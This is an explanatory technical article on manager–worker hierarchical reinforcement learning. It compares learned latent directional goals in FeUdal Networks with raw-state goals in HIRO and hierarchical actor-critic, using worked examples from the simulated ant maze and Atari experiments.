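# Latent and raw-state goal spaces in manager–worker reinforcement learning

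## Managers, workers and goal spaces

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to increase its total future reward. Manager–worker reinforcement learning splits the agent in two. A manager sets a short-term goal every few steps, and a worker chooses the individual actions and earns a separate reward for meeting the goal. Some designers have the system learn a goal space during training, while others define goals using the variables that already describe the environment, such as positions and joint angles.

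The manager–worker approach is a form of hierarchical reinforcement learning, which covers any agent that makes decisions at more than one timescale. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and lists the possible benefits of a hierarchy: better exploration, an easier way to work out which decision earned a delayed reward, skills that carry over to new tasks, and sometimes behaviour that a person can follow. But a hierarchy that is badly matched to the task can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour, which a policy that picks every action itself can always represent.

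### An ant in a maze

Much of the research uses a simulated robot called the ant. The Farama Foundation's version, *Ant*, has a torso and four legs of two segments each, with eight hinges in total. Its *state*, the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, has 15 numbers for position (the torso's x, y and height z, four numbers for its orientation, and the eight joint angles) and 14 for the matching velocities. The software hides x and y from the agent unless the user chooses to include them. An *action* is a set of eight torques, one per hinge. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number.

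A *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, and in all the recent work it is a neural network. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *value function* of a policy as the sum of rewards the agent can expect from a given state if it follows that policy. Most algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay; with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function is not known in advance, so many algorithms train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate it, and then adjust the policy to favour actions with high estimated value.

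The maze comes from *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the HIRO algorithm. The ant starts at (0, 0) in a ⊃-shaped corridor that runs east to (16, 0), north to (16, 16) and back west to (0, 16), where the target lies at test time. An episode lasts 500 steps, and the reward at each step is minus the straight-line distance to the target.

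That reward misleads a short-sighted agent. The distance is 16 at the start, rises to 22.6 at the first corner and falls back to 16 at the second. An ant that has walked 32 of the 48 units therefore earns the same reward per step as one that never moved, and an ant that heads straight for the target hits a wall. The agent must also first learn to walk by applying torques.

### The manager–worker loop

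With a manager and a worker, the same episode runs as follows.

1. The manager reads the state and outputs a goal, for instance "five units further north".
2. The worker reads the state and the goal and outputs an action, the eight torques.
3. The environment returns a new state and the task reward. A formula compares the new state with the goal and produces the worker's own payment, the *intrinsic reward*.
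4. The worker goes on acting under the same goal until c steps have passed. The number c is the *horizon*.
5. The manager collects the sum of the task rewards from those c steps. The starting state, the goal, that sum and the state after c steps make up one piece of experience for the manager, which then sets the next goal.

Both policies learn at the same time from the same trajectory. With c = 10, the manager makes 50 decisions in a 500-step episode. A reward 100 steps away is only ten decisions away, so at γ = 0.99 per decision it keeps about 90% of its weight. The worker has a ten-step problem with feedback at every step. Each policy therefore has an easier problem than a single policy would, provided that the other performs well.

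*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) proposed hierarchical actor-critic, in which the worker hands back control early if it reaches the goal, and the hierarchy can have more than two levels. The paper's ant agent has three levels. The top policy outputs a target state. The middle policy, which is both a worker for the top policy and a manager for the bottom one, takes this state as its goal and outputs a nearer target. The bottom policy outputs torques.

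Training both policies together causes *non-stationarity*, a problem that recurs throughout the literature. A goal is the manager's action, and its outcome depends on the worker. Early in training, the goal "five units north" might leave the ant on its back. A few hundred thousand steps later, the same goal from the same state moves the ant five units north. The maze and the physics are the same, but the manager's action now has a different effect.

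Levy and colleagues give two reasons why the same goal from the manager can lead to different results. The worker's policy changes as it learns, and the worker adds random noise to its actions to explore, so its results would vary even if it stopped learning. The problem is worst for *off-policy* methods, which need fewer interactions with the environment because they train on stored experience from earlier versions of the policies. A record that the goal "five units north" led nowhere may be accurate for an earlier worker but not for the current one. HIRO and hierarchical actor-critic both relabel the stored record, replacing its goal before the manager trains on it, but they choose the replacement by different rules.

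### The feudal origin

The division of labour goes back to *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992, usually cited as 1993), which modelled control on a fiefdom and followed two principles. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards its sub-manager for obeying, whether or not obedience serves the manager's own superior. A sub-manager can therefore become competent at small tasks long before the system has solved the large one, even when its orders were mistaken. Under *information hiding*, each level observes the state only at the coarseness of its own decisions. A sub-manager does not know what order its manager received, and a manager does not know what orders its sub-manager issues. Dayan and Hinton tested the system on a grid maze cut into quarters, then quarters of quarters, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west into a neighbouring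 region, or a search for the target inside the current one. It learned from an outcome only if the levels below had done as ordered. On a 32 by 32 maze, the system was slower at first than ordinary Q-learning (a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state), because it wasted many moves on impossible orders, but it later learned much faster. Dayan and Hinton had barely tuned either system and advised care with the comparison. One drawback they noted is that each sub-manager has to learn to carry out every order its manager could give, useful or not.

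Later systems follow the first principle to different degrees. HIRO's worker receives only the intrinsic reward. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017), which revived the idea with deep neural networks, trains its worker on a weighted sum of the intrinsic and task rewards.

### The goal map

In the 1992 maze a person had drawn the regions, and it was obvious when the agent had obeyed "go north". With an ant, or a video game, somebody has to say how a state compares with a goal. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, write this down as a function *f*, the *goal map*, which turns a state into a point in a space of *d* dimensions. The manager chooses its goal *g* from that space. When the worker arrives in a state *s′*, it receives

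r = −D(f(s′), g),

where D is a distance. The closer the new state's image lies to the goal, the higher the reward. Everything then hangs on *f*, and designers have three main options.

The simplest choice is to leave the state unchanged, so that *f* is the identity, as Levy and colleagues do. HIRO does nearly the same, but its goals for the ant cover only the 15 positional numbers and leave out the velocities. Such a goal specifies where the torso should be, which way it should face and how each leg should bend. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which of these matter. However, the distance weighs them unequally. If the torso is 5 units from its target and all eight joints are off by half a radian, the total distance is 5.2, against 5.0 with perfect joints. The worker therefore gains little by correcting its joints until the torso arrives, at which point they account for all of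 the remaining error.

*Hand-chosen coordinates* keep only some of the state variables. For a maze, the natural choice is x and y. The Farama Foundation's *Ant Maze* already defines its task this way. The target is a pair of coordinates, and the sparse reward is 1 when the torso is within half a metre of it and 0 otherwise. Using the same two coordinates as the goal space gives the manager a small, sensible set of goals. But a person has to know that location is what matters, and no goal in that space can specify a raised leg. In the HIRO paper, Nachum and colleagues acknowledged that some state dimensions make more natural goals than others, but they chose a generic goal space to avoid manual design.

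In a *learned latent space*, *f* is itself a neural network, and its outputs have no names or units. A latent goal for the ant might be (0.6, −0.8), and a reader cannot tell from these numbers whether it concerns the corridor, the joints or both. Feudal networks work this way. Latent goals are most attractive when the state is an image, because a manager that used raw states would have to output a whole target picture, pixel by pixel, which Nachum, Gu and colleagues regard as very hard to scale. But they also argue that a latent space learned only as a by-product of the task tends to be under-defined, meaning that some sub-tasks have no goal that expresses them.

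### Absolute, relative and directional goals

For a given *f*, the manager can state a goal within the space in different ways. An *absolute* goal is a point, and a *relative* goal is a change from the current state. A *directional* goal is the direction of that change, without its length.

Suppose the ant is at (16, 4), in the eastern arm of the maze, and the manager sets goals in x and y. The absolute goal (16, 9) and the relative goal (0, +5) specify the same spot, and a distance-based reward scores them identically. The directional goal is (0, 1), due north. Feudal networks score such goals by *cosine similarity*, which measures how well two directions agree and has a maximum of 1. If the ant moves half a unit north and stops, it is still 4.5 units from the target, but its cosine is 1. If it reaches (17, 8), it is only 1.4 units from the target, and its cosine is 0.97. The distance-based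 reward is much higher for the second outcome, while the directional reward is slightly higher for the first.

Relative and absolute goals differ for the manager, even when they give the worker the same reward. The relative goal (0, +5) means the same thing anywhere in the maze, so what the worker learns about it in one corridor may help in another. The absolute goal (16, 9) is reachable within ten steps from (16, 4) but not from (0, 0). Vezhnevets and colleagues give a similar reason for using directions, which is that a worker can shift the latent state in a given direction more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary new location.

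The table shows what the manager might output for the ant at (16, 4) under each combination, and where the three best-known systems fall.

| Goal map | Absolute | Relative | Directional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state, or nearly | Torso at (16, 9), with a set orientation and eight set joint angles (**hierarchical actor-critic**) | Torso 5 further north, with set changes in orientation and joint angles (**HIRO**) | Mostly north, with joints turning in set proportions |
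| Hand-chosen x and y | (16, 9) | (0, +5) | (0, 1) |
| Learned latent space | A point in the latent space | A shift in the latent space | A unit vector in the latent space (**feudal networks**) |

The compass orders of 1992 would sit in the middle row, since they name a move to the next region on a hand-drawn map. It matters more for reading the later literature that HIRO and feudal networks differ in both row and column. If one outperforms the other, we can't tell from the result alone whether the cause was raw coordinates or the switch from directions to displacements.

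### One space, two jobs

The goal space is at once the worker's reward function and the manager's action space, and the two roles pull in different directions.

The choice of *f* determines which differences between states affect the worker's reward. With x and y as the goal space, an ant lying on its back at (16, 9) has fully met the goal of reaching that point. A richer *f* rules this out, but it also rewards the worker for details that may be irrelevant to the maze. Raw coordinates give the worker a usable signal from the first step of training, before it can reach any goal and before the manager has learned anything from the task. Nachum and colleagues give this as the main reason for HIRO's choice of goal space. A latent space has to be learned first, and while *f* is still changing, the same goal vector can correspond to different behaviour at different points in training, which adds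 a second source of non-stationarity to the worker's learning.

Each dimension of the goal space adds a value that the manager must learn to choose. With three settings per coordinate, a goal space of x and y has 9 possible goals, while HIRO's 15 positional numbers give more than 14 million. The gap is smaller in practice because a neural network does not search by brute force, but the manager still has to learn from the task reward that the angle of the back left ankle hardly matters. A small space can lose distinctions that the task needs, because the manager cannot set different goals for states that *f* maps to the same point. If a learned map sent both ends of the corridor to the same latent point, no goal could send the ant to one end rather than the other.

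When a manager chooses the goals, a goal also need not mean what it appears to mean. Dayan and Hinton had observed that sub-managers need not understand their orders at first, since an order acquires its meaning from the behaviour it comes to produce. More formally, Nachum, Gu and colleagues treat the goal as an identifier for a low-level behaviour, which the manager selects for its effect. On that view, the vector (0, +5) need not describe where the ant will go. If the worker happens to respond to it by turning the corner, a manager that learns only from the task reward will come to choose it when a corner is ahead.

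## How feudal networks set goals as directions in a learned space

Feudal networks (FuN) learn to play video games from the images on the screen. They aren't given coordinates, so the manager has to learn the space in which it sets goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues made each goal a direction in which the latent state should move over the next c steps. The manager and worker policies both train on the cosine between the goal and the movement that followed it.

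### From the screen to an action

At every step, FuN turns an image into a choice of action as follows.

1. A convolutional network, the standard design for images, compresses the screen into a vector z of 256 numbers. The manager and the worker both use z.
2. The manager passes z through one more layer to get its latent state s. Steps 1 and 2 together are FuN's goal map.
3. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, reads s and outputs a vector. The manager divides this vector by its own length, so the goal g always has length 1.
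4. FuN adds up the last c goals, and a linear projection φ turns the sum into a shorter vector w of 16 numbers.
5. The worker's own recurrent network reads z and outputs a matrix U, which has a row of 16 numbers for each available action.
6. Each action's score is the dot product of its row with w. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the worker draws its action from them.

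In symbols, the worker's policy at step t is

π_t = softmax(U_t w_t), with w_t = φ(g_{t−c} + … + g_t).

FuN's manager issues a new goal at every step instead of holding one goal for c steps. The worker acts on the sum of the last c goals, and the manager learns from the movement over the c steps after each goal. Vezhnevets and colleagues set the horizon c to 10 steps, which is 40 game frames because the agent repeats each action for four frames.

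Because the goals are summed, the manager's influence changes gradually and depends on how consistent its goals are. Ten goals that point in the same direction add up to a vector of length 10, which can separate the action scores widely. If five point in one direction and five in the opposite direction, they cancel out, every action scores zero, and the worker picks at random.

The projection φ multiplies the summed goals by a matrix of learned weights and adds no constant term, or *bias*. With a bias, the worker could learn to set all the weights to zero and act on the constant alone, ignoring the manager's goals. Without one, zero weights give a zero vector and random actions. The goals therefore affect the worker's actions unless it acts at random, but it may still not follow them. The projection also discards information because it reduces goals from a much larger latent space to 16 dimensions.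 Some different goals become identical after projection, even though the worker's intrinsic reward depends on the full vector. Since φ learns from the worker's own training signal, it can come to keep the differences that matter for acting.

The manager's memory is a *dilated LSTM*, a version of the LSTM (a common kind of recurrent network) that holds ten separate sets of memory and updates them in rotation. Each set changes only every tenth step, which helps it preserve information for longer.

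### Training the manager on where the worker went

The manager's learning rule is

∇g_t = A_t ∇_θ cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t(θ)).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and s_{t+c} − s_t is the *displacement*, the change in the latent state over the c steps after the goal is set. A_t is the *advantage*, the discounted reward that followed minus the reward that the manager's critic predicted. The gradient ∇_θ gives the change in the weights that would raise the cosine fastest. The rule turns the goal towards the direction in which the latent state moved if the advantage is positive, and away from it if the advantage is negative.

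Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, the goal is (0, 1) and the displacement is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.8. Adding a small multiple of (0.6, 0) to the goal turns it towards the displacement. With an advantage of 2 and a step size of 0.1, the goal becomes (0.12, 1), or about (0.12, 0.99) after rescaling to length 1, and the cosine rises to 0.87. With an advantage of −2, the goal turns the other way and the cosine falls to 0.72. In the real system, the update changes the weights instead of the goal vector, but the direction of change is the same.

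An ordinary policy gradient, the standard way to train a policy directly on reward, instead makes the goal that the manager issued more or less likely. Suppose the manager's goal was north, but the worker went east and found a key. The ordinary rule would reinforce "north" in that state, although north had nothing to do with the key. FuN's rule would turn the goal towards east. Because it turns goals only towards movements that took place, FuN's rule may also favour goals that the worker can reach.

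Vezhnevets and colleagues call their rule the *transition policy gradient* and derive it in four steps.

1. Imagine a manager that picks one sub-policy, which then runs for c steps. From a given state, each sub-policy leads to some probability distribution over the states where the agent ends up.
2. Combine the manager's choice with that distribution. The result is a rule that assigns a probability to each end state, given the starting state. Formally this is a policy whose "actions" are end states.
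3. Apply the standard policy gradient theorem to it. The gradient is the expected value of the advantage times ∇_θ log p(s_{t+c} | s_t, o_t), where o_t is the chosen sub-policy.
4. Assume that the direction of the displacement follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on the goal, so that p is proportional to e^{cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)}. The logarithm of p is then the cosine plus a constant, and the gradient in step 3 becomes the manager's rule.

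The von Mises–Fisher distribution is a bell curve for directions. The mean direction is the most likely, and the probability falls off equally on all sides of it. In FuN's version, a displacement exactly along the goal is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as one in the opposite direction. The general distribution also has a parameter for how tightly the directions cluster. FuN fixes this parameter, and a different value would only rescale the update.

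The assumption lets the manager learn without considering the many paths a worker might take between two states, because it has a model of where the worker will end up. The model is wrong at the start of training, when the worker ignores the manager's goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that it should become reasonably accurate, because the intrinsic reward uses the same cosine and so trains the worker to behave as the model predicts.

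The match may not be close. The derivation gives each sub-policy c uninterrupted steps, whereas the real manager issues new goals during those steps and the worker acts on their sum. The worker also earns the task reward, which can lead it away from the manager's goal. And a distribution with one peak cannot describe the effect of obstacles. If a wall blocks the way north, an agent with the goal "north" may slide east on some attempts and west on others, and rarely end up north, the direction the model treats as most likely. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the update as approximate.

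### Why no gradient passes from the worker to the manager

Every part of FuN is differentiable, but Vezhnevets and colleagues chose not to train it as a single network because doing so would make the goals meaningless. The worker's gradients would flow back through φ into the goals, and the manager would learn to output whatever helped the worker choose good actions. A goal would become another hidden layer that could carry any information in any code, and the goal (0, 1) would not need to correspond to movement along the second latent dimension.

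*Option-critic*, a related system, learns a set of sub-policies and a policy for switching between them. Both levels learn from the task reward alone, and the hierarchy tends to degenerate, so that either one sub-policy does everything or the upper level switches at every step. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this to primitive actions being enough to solve any task, which means the reward alone does not encourage the system to keep a real hierarchy. FuN avoids this problem by giving each level its own training signal. The manager learns from the task reward through its cosine rule, and the worker's intrinsic reward encourages it to follow the manager's direction.

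Vezhnevets and colleagues also treated the latent states in the displacement s_{t+c} − s_t as fixed numbers when computing the manager's gradient. These states come from the manager's own network, so its weights θ affect the displacement as well as the goal. A full gradient could therefore raise the cosine either by pointing the goal at the displacement or by changing the latent space until the displacement matched the goal. The second way has trivial solutions. For example, the network could learn a latent state that always drifts in one direction, whatever happens in the game, and a manager that always outputs that direction. Every goal would then succeed without carrying any information.

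The layer that produces s also feeds the manager's recurrent network, so training the manager to choose better directions trains the latent space too. Murphy points out, however, that FuN does not guarantee that its learned goal space allows optimal behaviour. The task reward also shapes the space. Klissarov and colleagues note that when rewards are too rare to train the manager well, its goals may fail to drive the worker's learning.

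### A reward that ignores distance

The worker's intrinsic reward at step t looks back over the last c goals and averages how well the latent state has followed each of them:

r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), summed over i = 1, …, c.

The worker trains on the task reward plus α times this intrinsic reward. The weight α is between 0 and 1, and Vezhnevets and colleagues drew it at random for each run. The worker and the manager can use different discount factors, so the worker can focus on immediate rewards while the manager gives more weight to later ones.

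The displacement (0.6, 0.8) has a length of 1 and gives a reward of 0.8 for the goal (0, 1). The displacements (0.06, 0.08) and (6, 8) give the same reward, because the cosine divides by the displacement's length.

The cosine reward ignores distance, which suits a learned space because such a space has no fixed units. If training doubled every number in the latent state, a distance-based reward would change even though the agent behaved as before, but the cosine would stay the same. The cosine also always lies between −1 and 1, so a given α has a similar effect throughout training. Like a relative goal in the maze, a direction can apply in many places. Vezhnevets and colleagues give the examples of evading an enemy and, in the submarine game *Seaquest*, swimming up for air. *When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) makes the related argument that, in a puzzle-solving network whose internal state keeps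 changing, a fixed target would be brittle, while a direction lets the manager commit to a plan without overspecifying how the worker carries it out.

The worker, like the ant that stopped half a unit north, has no information about how far to go. The manager can make it stop at a particular place only by issuing different goals. Noise can also easily swamp very small movements, and the reward then depends on the direction of the noise. The worker does have to keep moving, since a state that hasn't changed for c steps has no direction to score. If progress towards a door requires covering ground, the task reward has to provide the incentive to cover it.

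Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, addressed a version of this problem in Director, a later manager–worker agent. Director's goals are points in a latent space, and its reward compares the latent state with the goal. Hafner and colleagues argue that a plain cosine would give the worker an incentive to stay near the origin, where a tiny movement can align its state with any goal. FuN measures displacement from the agent's earlier state, so its worker could align with any goal through a tiny movement from any point. In Director, they divide both vectors by the longer of the two lengths, rather than each by its own. In the example above, their formula still gives 0.8 for the displacement (0.6, 0.8) but only 0.08 for (0.06, 0.08). This fix requires the goal's length to be meaningful, which it isn't in FuN.

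### Atari and DeepMind Lab

The 2017 experiments compared FuN with a flat agent (one without a manager) that used an LSTM on top of the same image network and had roughly as many parameters. Both learned with A3C, which runs many copies of the agent in parallel. For each method, Vezhnevets and colleagues ran 100 experiments with randomly drawn settings, and their learning curves average the five best runs by final score. The curves therefore show the performance of well-tuned agents but not how often the other runs failed.

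FuN's most prominent result was on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must collect keys, open doors and avoid traps, with long stretches between rewards. The flat agent made no progress until Vezhnevets and colleagues searched a wider range of settings for it. It then needed more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points, the score for taking the key and opening a door in the first room, and it stayed at that score until about 900 million steps. FuN solved the first room in under 200 million steps, visited several other rooms, and scored up to 2600 points. Its goals in the first room corresponded to recognisable waypoints such as the ladder and the key.

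Part of the gap may come from the discount factor, which was 0.999 for FuN's manager and 0.99 for the flat agent. A reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its value at 0.999 and less than 1% at 0.99, which matters in a game with so few rewards. Splitting the agent into a manager and a worker made the higher discount factor practical, since the worker kept 0.99. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the goals themselves.

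*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) still lists the game among the hardest exploration tests on Atari. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) describes the first level as having 24 rooms, at least 15 of which a player must visit to finish it.

Results on ten other Atari games were mixed. Vezhnevets and colleagues tried two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.95, for both the manager and the flat agent.

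| Outcome | Games | Details |
|---|---|---|
| FuN ahead | *Ms. Pacman*, *Amidar*, *Gravitar*, *Enduro*, *Frostbite* | On *Frostbite*, FuN scored seven times as much as the rest. Every flat agent failed completely on *Enduro*, where a car must accelerate and steer for a long time before the first reward. |
| About equal | *Hero*, *Space Invaders* | All the agents performed equally well. |
| Flat agent ahead | *Seaquest*, *Breakout*, *Alien* | On *Seaquest* and *Breakout*, the best agent was a flat one with a discount of 0.95. |

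The pattern fits the idea that a manager helps when rewards come late. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that on *Seaquest* and *Breakout* an agent does better by pursuing immediate rewards, so a manager can add little. FuN's results also depended on the manager's discount. The best value was 0.99 on *Ms. Pacman*, *Amidar* and *Gravitar*, but 0.95 on *Frostbite*.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also compared FuN with option-critic on four games. After 200 million steps, FuN had a similar score on *Seaquest*, twice the score on *Ms. Pacman*, more than three times the score on *Zaxxon* and over 20 times the score on *Asterix*. They took approximate option-critic scores from its original paper, which reported results similar to those of DQN, an earlier flat agent. FuN was built on the much stronger A3C, so these ratios don't separate the benefit of the goals from that of a better learning algorithm.

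The remaining tests took place in DeepMind Lab, a 3D environment seen in the first person, and they required memory.

- In the *water maze*, the agent searches a circular pool for a hidden platform. The platform stays put for the whole episode while the agent restarts from random places.
- In the *T-maze*, two objects lie at the ends of the arms. One gives +1 and the other −1, and the agent has to remember which is which when it returns to the start. A harder version varies the length of the corridors.
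- In *non-match*, the agent sees an object in one room and must pick the different object in the next, for 10 points. Picking the same object costs 10 points.

FuN learned faster than the flat agent and ended with a higher reward on these tasks. In the water maze, a FuN agent first searched in different places. After finding the platform, it searched on later trials along a circle at the platform's distance from the centre, and found it every time. The flat agent circled at about the same radius throughout and seemed not to use its memory.

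### Removing one part at a time

An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Vezhnevets and colleagues ran several ablations, which are more informative about the goals than the comparison with a flat agent.

Two of the ablations in "FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" changed how the manager learns. One kept the architecture but dropped the intrinsic reward and trained the goals with the worker's gradients, which is the single-network approach the paper argues against. The other trained the manager with an ordinary policy gradient, treating the goal as a sample from a Gaussian centred on the manager's output. Both learned to some degree but did significantly worse than the full system. These results support the transition policy gradient as a way to train the manager. They are weaker evidence for the von Mises–Fisher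 assumption behind it, since a rule can work well even if its derivation is loose.

A third version trained the worker on the intrinsic reward alone, as in the original feudal scheme of 1992. It beat the other variants but fell short of the full system. Hafner and colleagues see FuN's reliance on the task reward as a weakness, arguing that if the worker learns from that reward directly, it is unclear how much the manager contributes. The third version's result partly answers this objection, because its worker learned only from the manager's directions. A separate test of the weight α also helps answer it. On *Gravitar* and *Amidar* the score rose with α, which suggests that following the manager's directions was useful in itself, but on other games the best weight could be less than 1. Director's worker normally receives only the goal reward, but Hafner and colleagues found that adding the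 task reward improved its performance too.

Other ablations changed the manager's timescale. Replacing the dilated LSTM with an ordinary one made FuN fail catastrophically. However, a flat agent, which has no manager, generally did worse with a dilated LSTM than with an ordinary one. Cutting the horizon c from 10 to 1 hurt performance, but less than the other changes did.

Chadha adds FuN-style directions of length 1 to a network that solves visual puzzles, where the worker's steps are updates to the network's internal state. Goals that changed at every step gave a training error of 1.674, worse than the 1.640 of the same network without goals. Goals held for three steps lowered it to 1.544. The advantage is less certain than this result suggests, because five repeated runs of the three-step setting averaged 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.045, the same size as the average lead over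 the network without goals. Putting more weight on following the direction erased the benefit. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026) uses the same kind of directional goal in a similar network, so FuN's construction is still in use for problems very different from Atari games.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also tested whether a trained manager could work with a changed worker. They took agents trained with each action repeated for four frames, removed the repetition, and multiplied the horizon and the number of memory sets by four to compensate. After further training, the transferred FuN agents beat every alternative, including FuN trained from scratch, and the transfer helped on every game tested. A flat agent transferred in a similar way benefited only on *Ms. Pacman*. These results are consistent with the manager learning where to go and the worker learning how to get there. However, the worker's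 weights were also transferred, so the test doesn't isolate the manager.

The ablation most relevant to the choice of goal type replaced directions with absolute goals, which are points in the latent space, and adjusted the worker's reward to match. Performance dropped significantly. Directions differ from points in two ways, since they are relative to the current state and have no length, and either difference could explain the drop. No version used relative goals with a length, which would have separated the two effects. The 2017 results show that FuN could beat a well-tuned LSTM agent of its time on games with delayed rewards, and that directions worked better than points in FuN's latent space. They don't compare latent goals with raw-state goals, because every version of FuN set its goals in the latent space and the flat agents had no goals.

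## How HIRO and hierarchical actor-critic use states as goals

HIRO and hierarchical actor-critic (HAC) both express goals in the environment's state variables, but HIRO's goals are relative and HAC's are absolute. They also differ in how they reward the worker and correct the manager's old experience.

### A relative goal with a fixed target

Every c steps, HIRO's manager reads the state s and outputs a goal g, the change in the state that the worker should bring about. The target is therefore s + g. The remaining change differs after every step the ant takes, so HIRO keeps updating the goal. Nachum and colleagues call the update rule the *goal transition*:

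h(s, g, s′) = s + g − s′

Here s′ is the state after the step. The worker's reward for the step is minus the straight-line distance from the new state to the target:

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

The expression inside the bars is the updated goal, so the reward is minus the length of whatever is left to do.

Suppose the ant is at (2, 3) and the manager sets the goal (4, 0) in x and y, which puts the target at (6, 3). If the ant moves to (2.5, 3.2), the goal becomes (3.5, −0.2) and the worker receives a reward of −√(3.5² + 0.2²), or about −3.51. If the ant then moves to (3.1, 3.1), the goal becomes (2.9, −0.1) and the reward rises to about −2.90. The target stays at (6, 3). Without the goal transition, the goal would remain (4, 0) and the target would move with the ant. When the ant reached (2.5, 3.2), for example, the target would be at (6.5, 3.2).

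HIRO's manager therefore sets goals relative to the current state, but between its decisions they work like absolute goals. This gives HIRO's worker a point to stop at, unlike the worker in a feudal network. If the ant overshoots its target of (6, 3) and reaches (7, 3), the goal becomes (−1, 0) and the reward falls to −1, whereas a cosine reward for "east" would still be at its maximum.

### A signal from the first step

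Nachum and colleagues argue for raw coordinates because they give the worker a useful reward before it can reach any goal. An untrained worker outputs mostly random torques, but some move the ant slightly closer to the target than others and so earn slightly more reward. That difference is enough for the worker's critic to start to distinguish good torques from bad ones. The manager's early goals are arbitrary, but trying to reach them still teaches the worker to move.

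As evidence, Nachum and colleagues compared HIRO with variants that borrow parts of FuN, and the learned goal space did very badly on the ant tasks. But their argument depends on both raw coordinates and a reward that changes smoothly with distance, and HAC has only the raw coordinates. Its worker receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, whichever way the ant moves, so at the start of training it learns nothing from the goals it misses. HAC therefore gets its early signal by rewriting the worker's experience.

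### Metres, radians and quaternions

The example above used only x and y, but HIRO's goals for the ant have 15 numbers in three kinds of unit. Gymnasium, the library that includes the standard ant, gives joint angles in radians and orientation as a *quaternion*, four numbers that together describe a rotation. HIRO's reward combines these and the torso's position into one distance, as if they were the same kind of quantity.

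For the ant at (2.5, 3.2), eight joints that are each off by 0.5 radians contribute √(8 × 0.5²), or about 1.41, but they increase the total distance only from 3.51 to about 3.78. When the torso is half a unit from its target, the same joint errors bring the total to 1.5. Correcting the joints would then reduce it to 0.5, while covering the last half unit would reduce it only to 1.41. The distance therefore favours walking first and posing last, which is an unintended effect of the units. If the simulator had measured length in centimetres, the joints would hardly have counted.

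Turning the ant to face the opposite way changes its orientation quaternion by 1.41, which gives the same penalty as eight joints each being half a radian off. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, but the distance between them is 2, so the reward can penalise an ant that already faces the right way. A quaternion must have length 1 to describe a rotation. HIRO adds the goal to the quaternion component by component, so the result usually has a different length, and then no posture can match that part of the goal exactly.

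### Relabelling with ten candidates

HIRO's manager learns from a replay buffer of its last 200,000 decisions. In *hiro pytorch*, an independent reimplementation of HIRO, the manager decides every ten steps, so the full buffer covers two million steps. Its oldest records show how the worker behaved two million steps earlier in training.

When the worker changes, each record still correctly shows the movement and task reward that the torques produced from the recorded states. Only the goal goes out of date, because the current worker may respond to it differently. HIRO therefore looks for a goal that would lead the current worker to do what the old worker did, and replaces the recorded goal with it.

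1. Take a stored record in which the ant started at s_t, ended c steps later at s_{t+c}, and had the goal g_t.
2. Collect ten candidate goals. One is the original goal, and another is the achieved change, s_{t+c} − s_t. The other eight are random draws from a bell curve centred on the achieved change. The curve's standard deviation in each dimension is a quarter of the full range that the manager may use, which comes to 5 units for x and y.
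3. For each candidate, use the goal transition to work out the goal that the worker would have received at each of the c steps.
4. Give the current worker the stored states and these goals, and compare its torques with the stored ones. The candidate's score is −½ Σ ‖a_i − μ(s_i, g̃_i)‖², where a_i is the stored action at step i, μ is the current worker and g̃_i is the candidate goal at that step.
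5. Train the manager as if it had set the candidate with the highest score.

The score is the log-probability that the current worker, with its exploration noise, would have taken the stored actions, up to a constant factor and an added constant. With ten steps and eight torques, each candidate's score depends on 80 comparisons.

Suppose the manager once set the goal "five units north", and an early worker stumbled and ended up two units east. If the current worker can walk north, its torques under that goal would be very different from the recorded ones. A candidate near "two units east" is then likely to score better, and the manager learns the value of going two units east from that spot. If the current worker still stumbles when given "five units north", the original goal may score best, and the record stays unchanged and is still accurate. The winning candidate is only the best match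 to the recorded torques, so it may differ from the place the ant reached.

Ten candidates are a thin sample of a 15-dimensional space, and Nachum and colleagues describe the method as approximate. They also tried other corrections, none of which worked as well in preliminary experiments:

- **Importance weighting** keeps the original goal and changes how much the record counts. The weight multiplies, over the c steps, the probability that the current worker would take the stored action divided by the probability that the old worker would. This estimate is unbiased, but it varies enormously. If the current worker is 1.5 times as likely to take each of ten actions, the record counts 58 times over. If it is half as likely, the record counts for a thousandth.
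- **Importance-based relabelling** looks for a goal that brings this weight close to 1. Such a goal may not exist, so some bias remains.
- **Model-based relabelling** assumes that the worker roughly achieves its goals. It replaces the goal with a draw centred on the achieved change, or replaces the end state with a draw centred on the original target. Nachum and colleagues compare the assumption to the one behind FuN's transition policy gradient.

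Nachum and colleagues found that a version of HIRO trained on uncorrected records could do quite well, better than the theory might suggest. The correction helped significantly on the two hardest tasks. In *Ant Push*, the ant must go around a movable block and push it aside, because pushing it straight ahead blocks the route. In *Ant Fall*, it must push a block into a chasm and walk across it.

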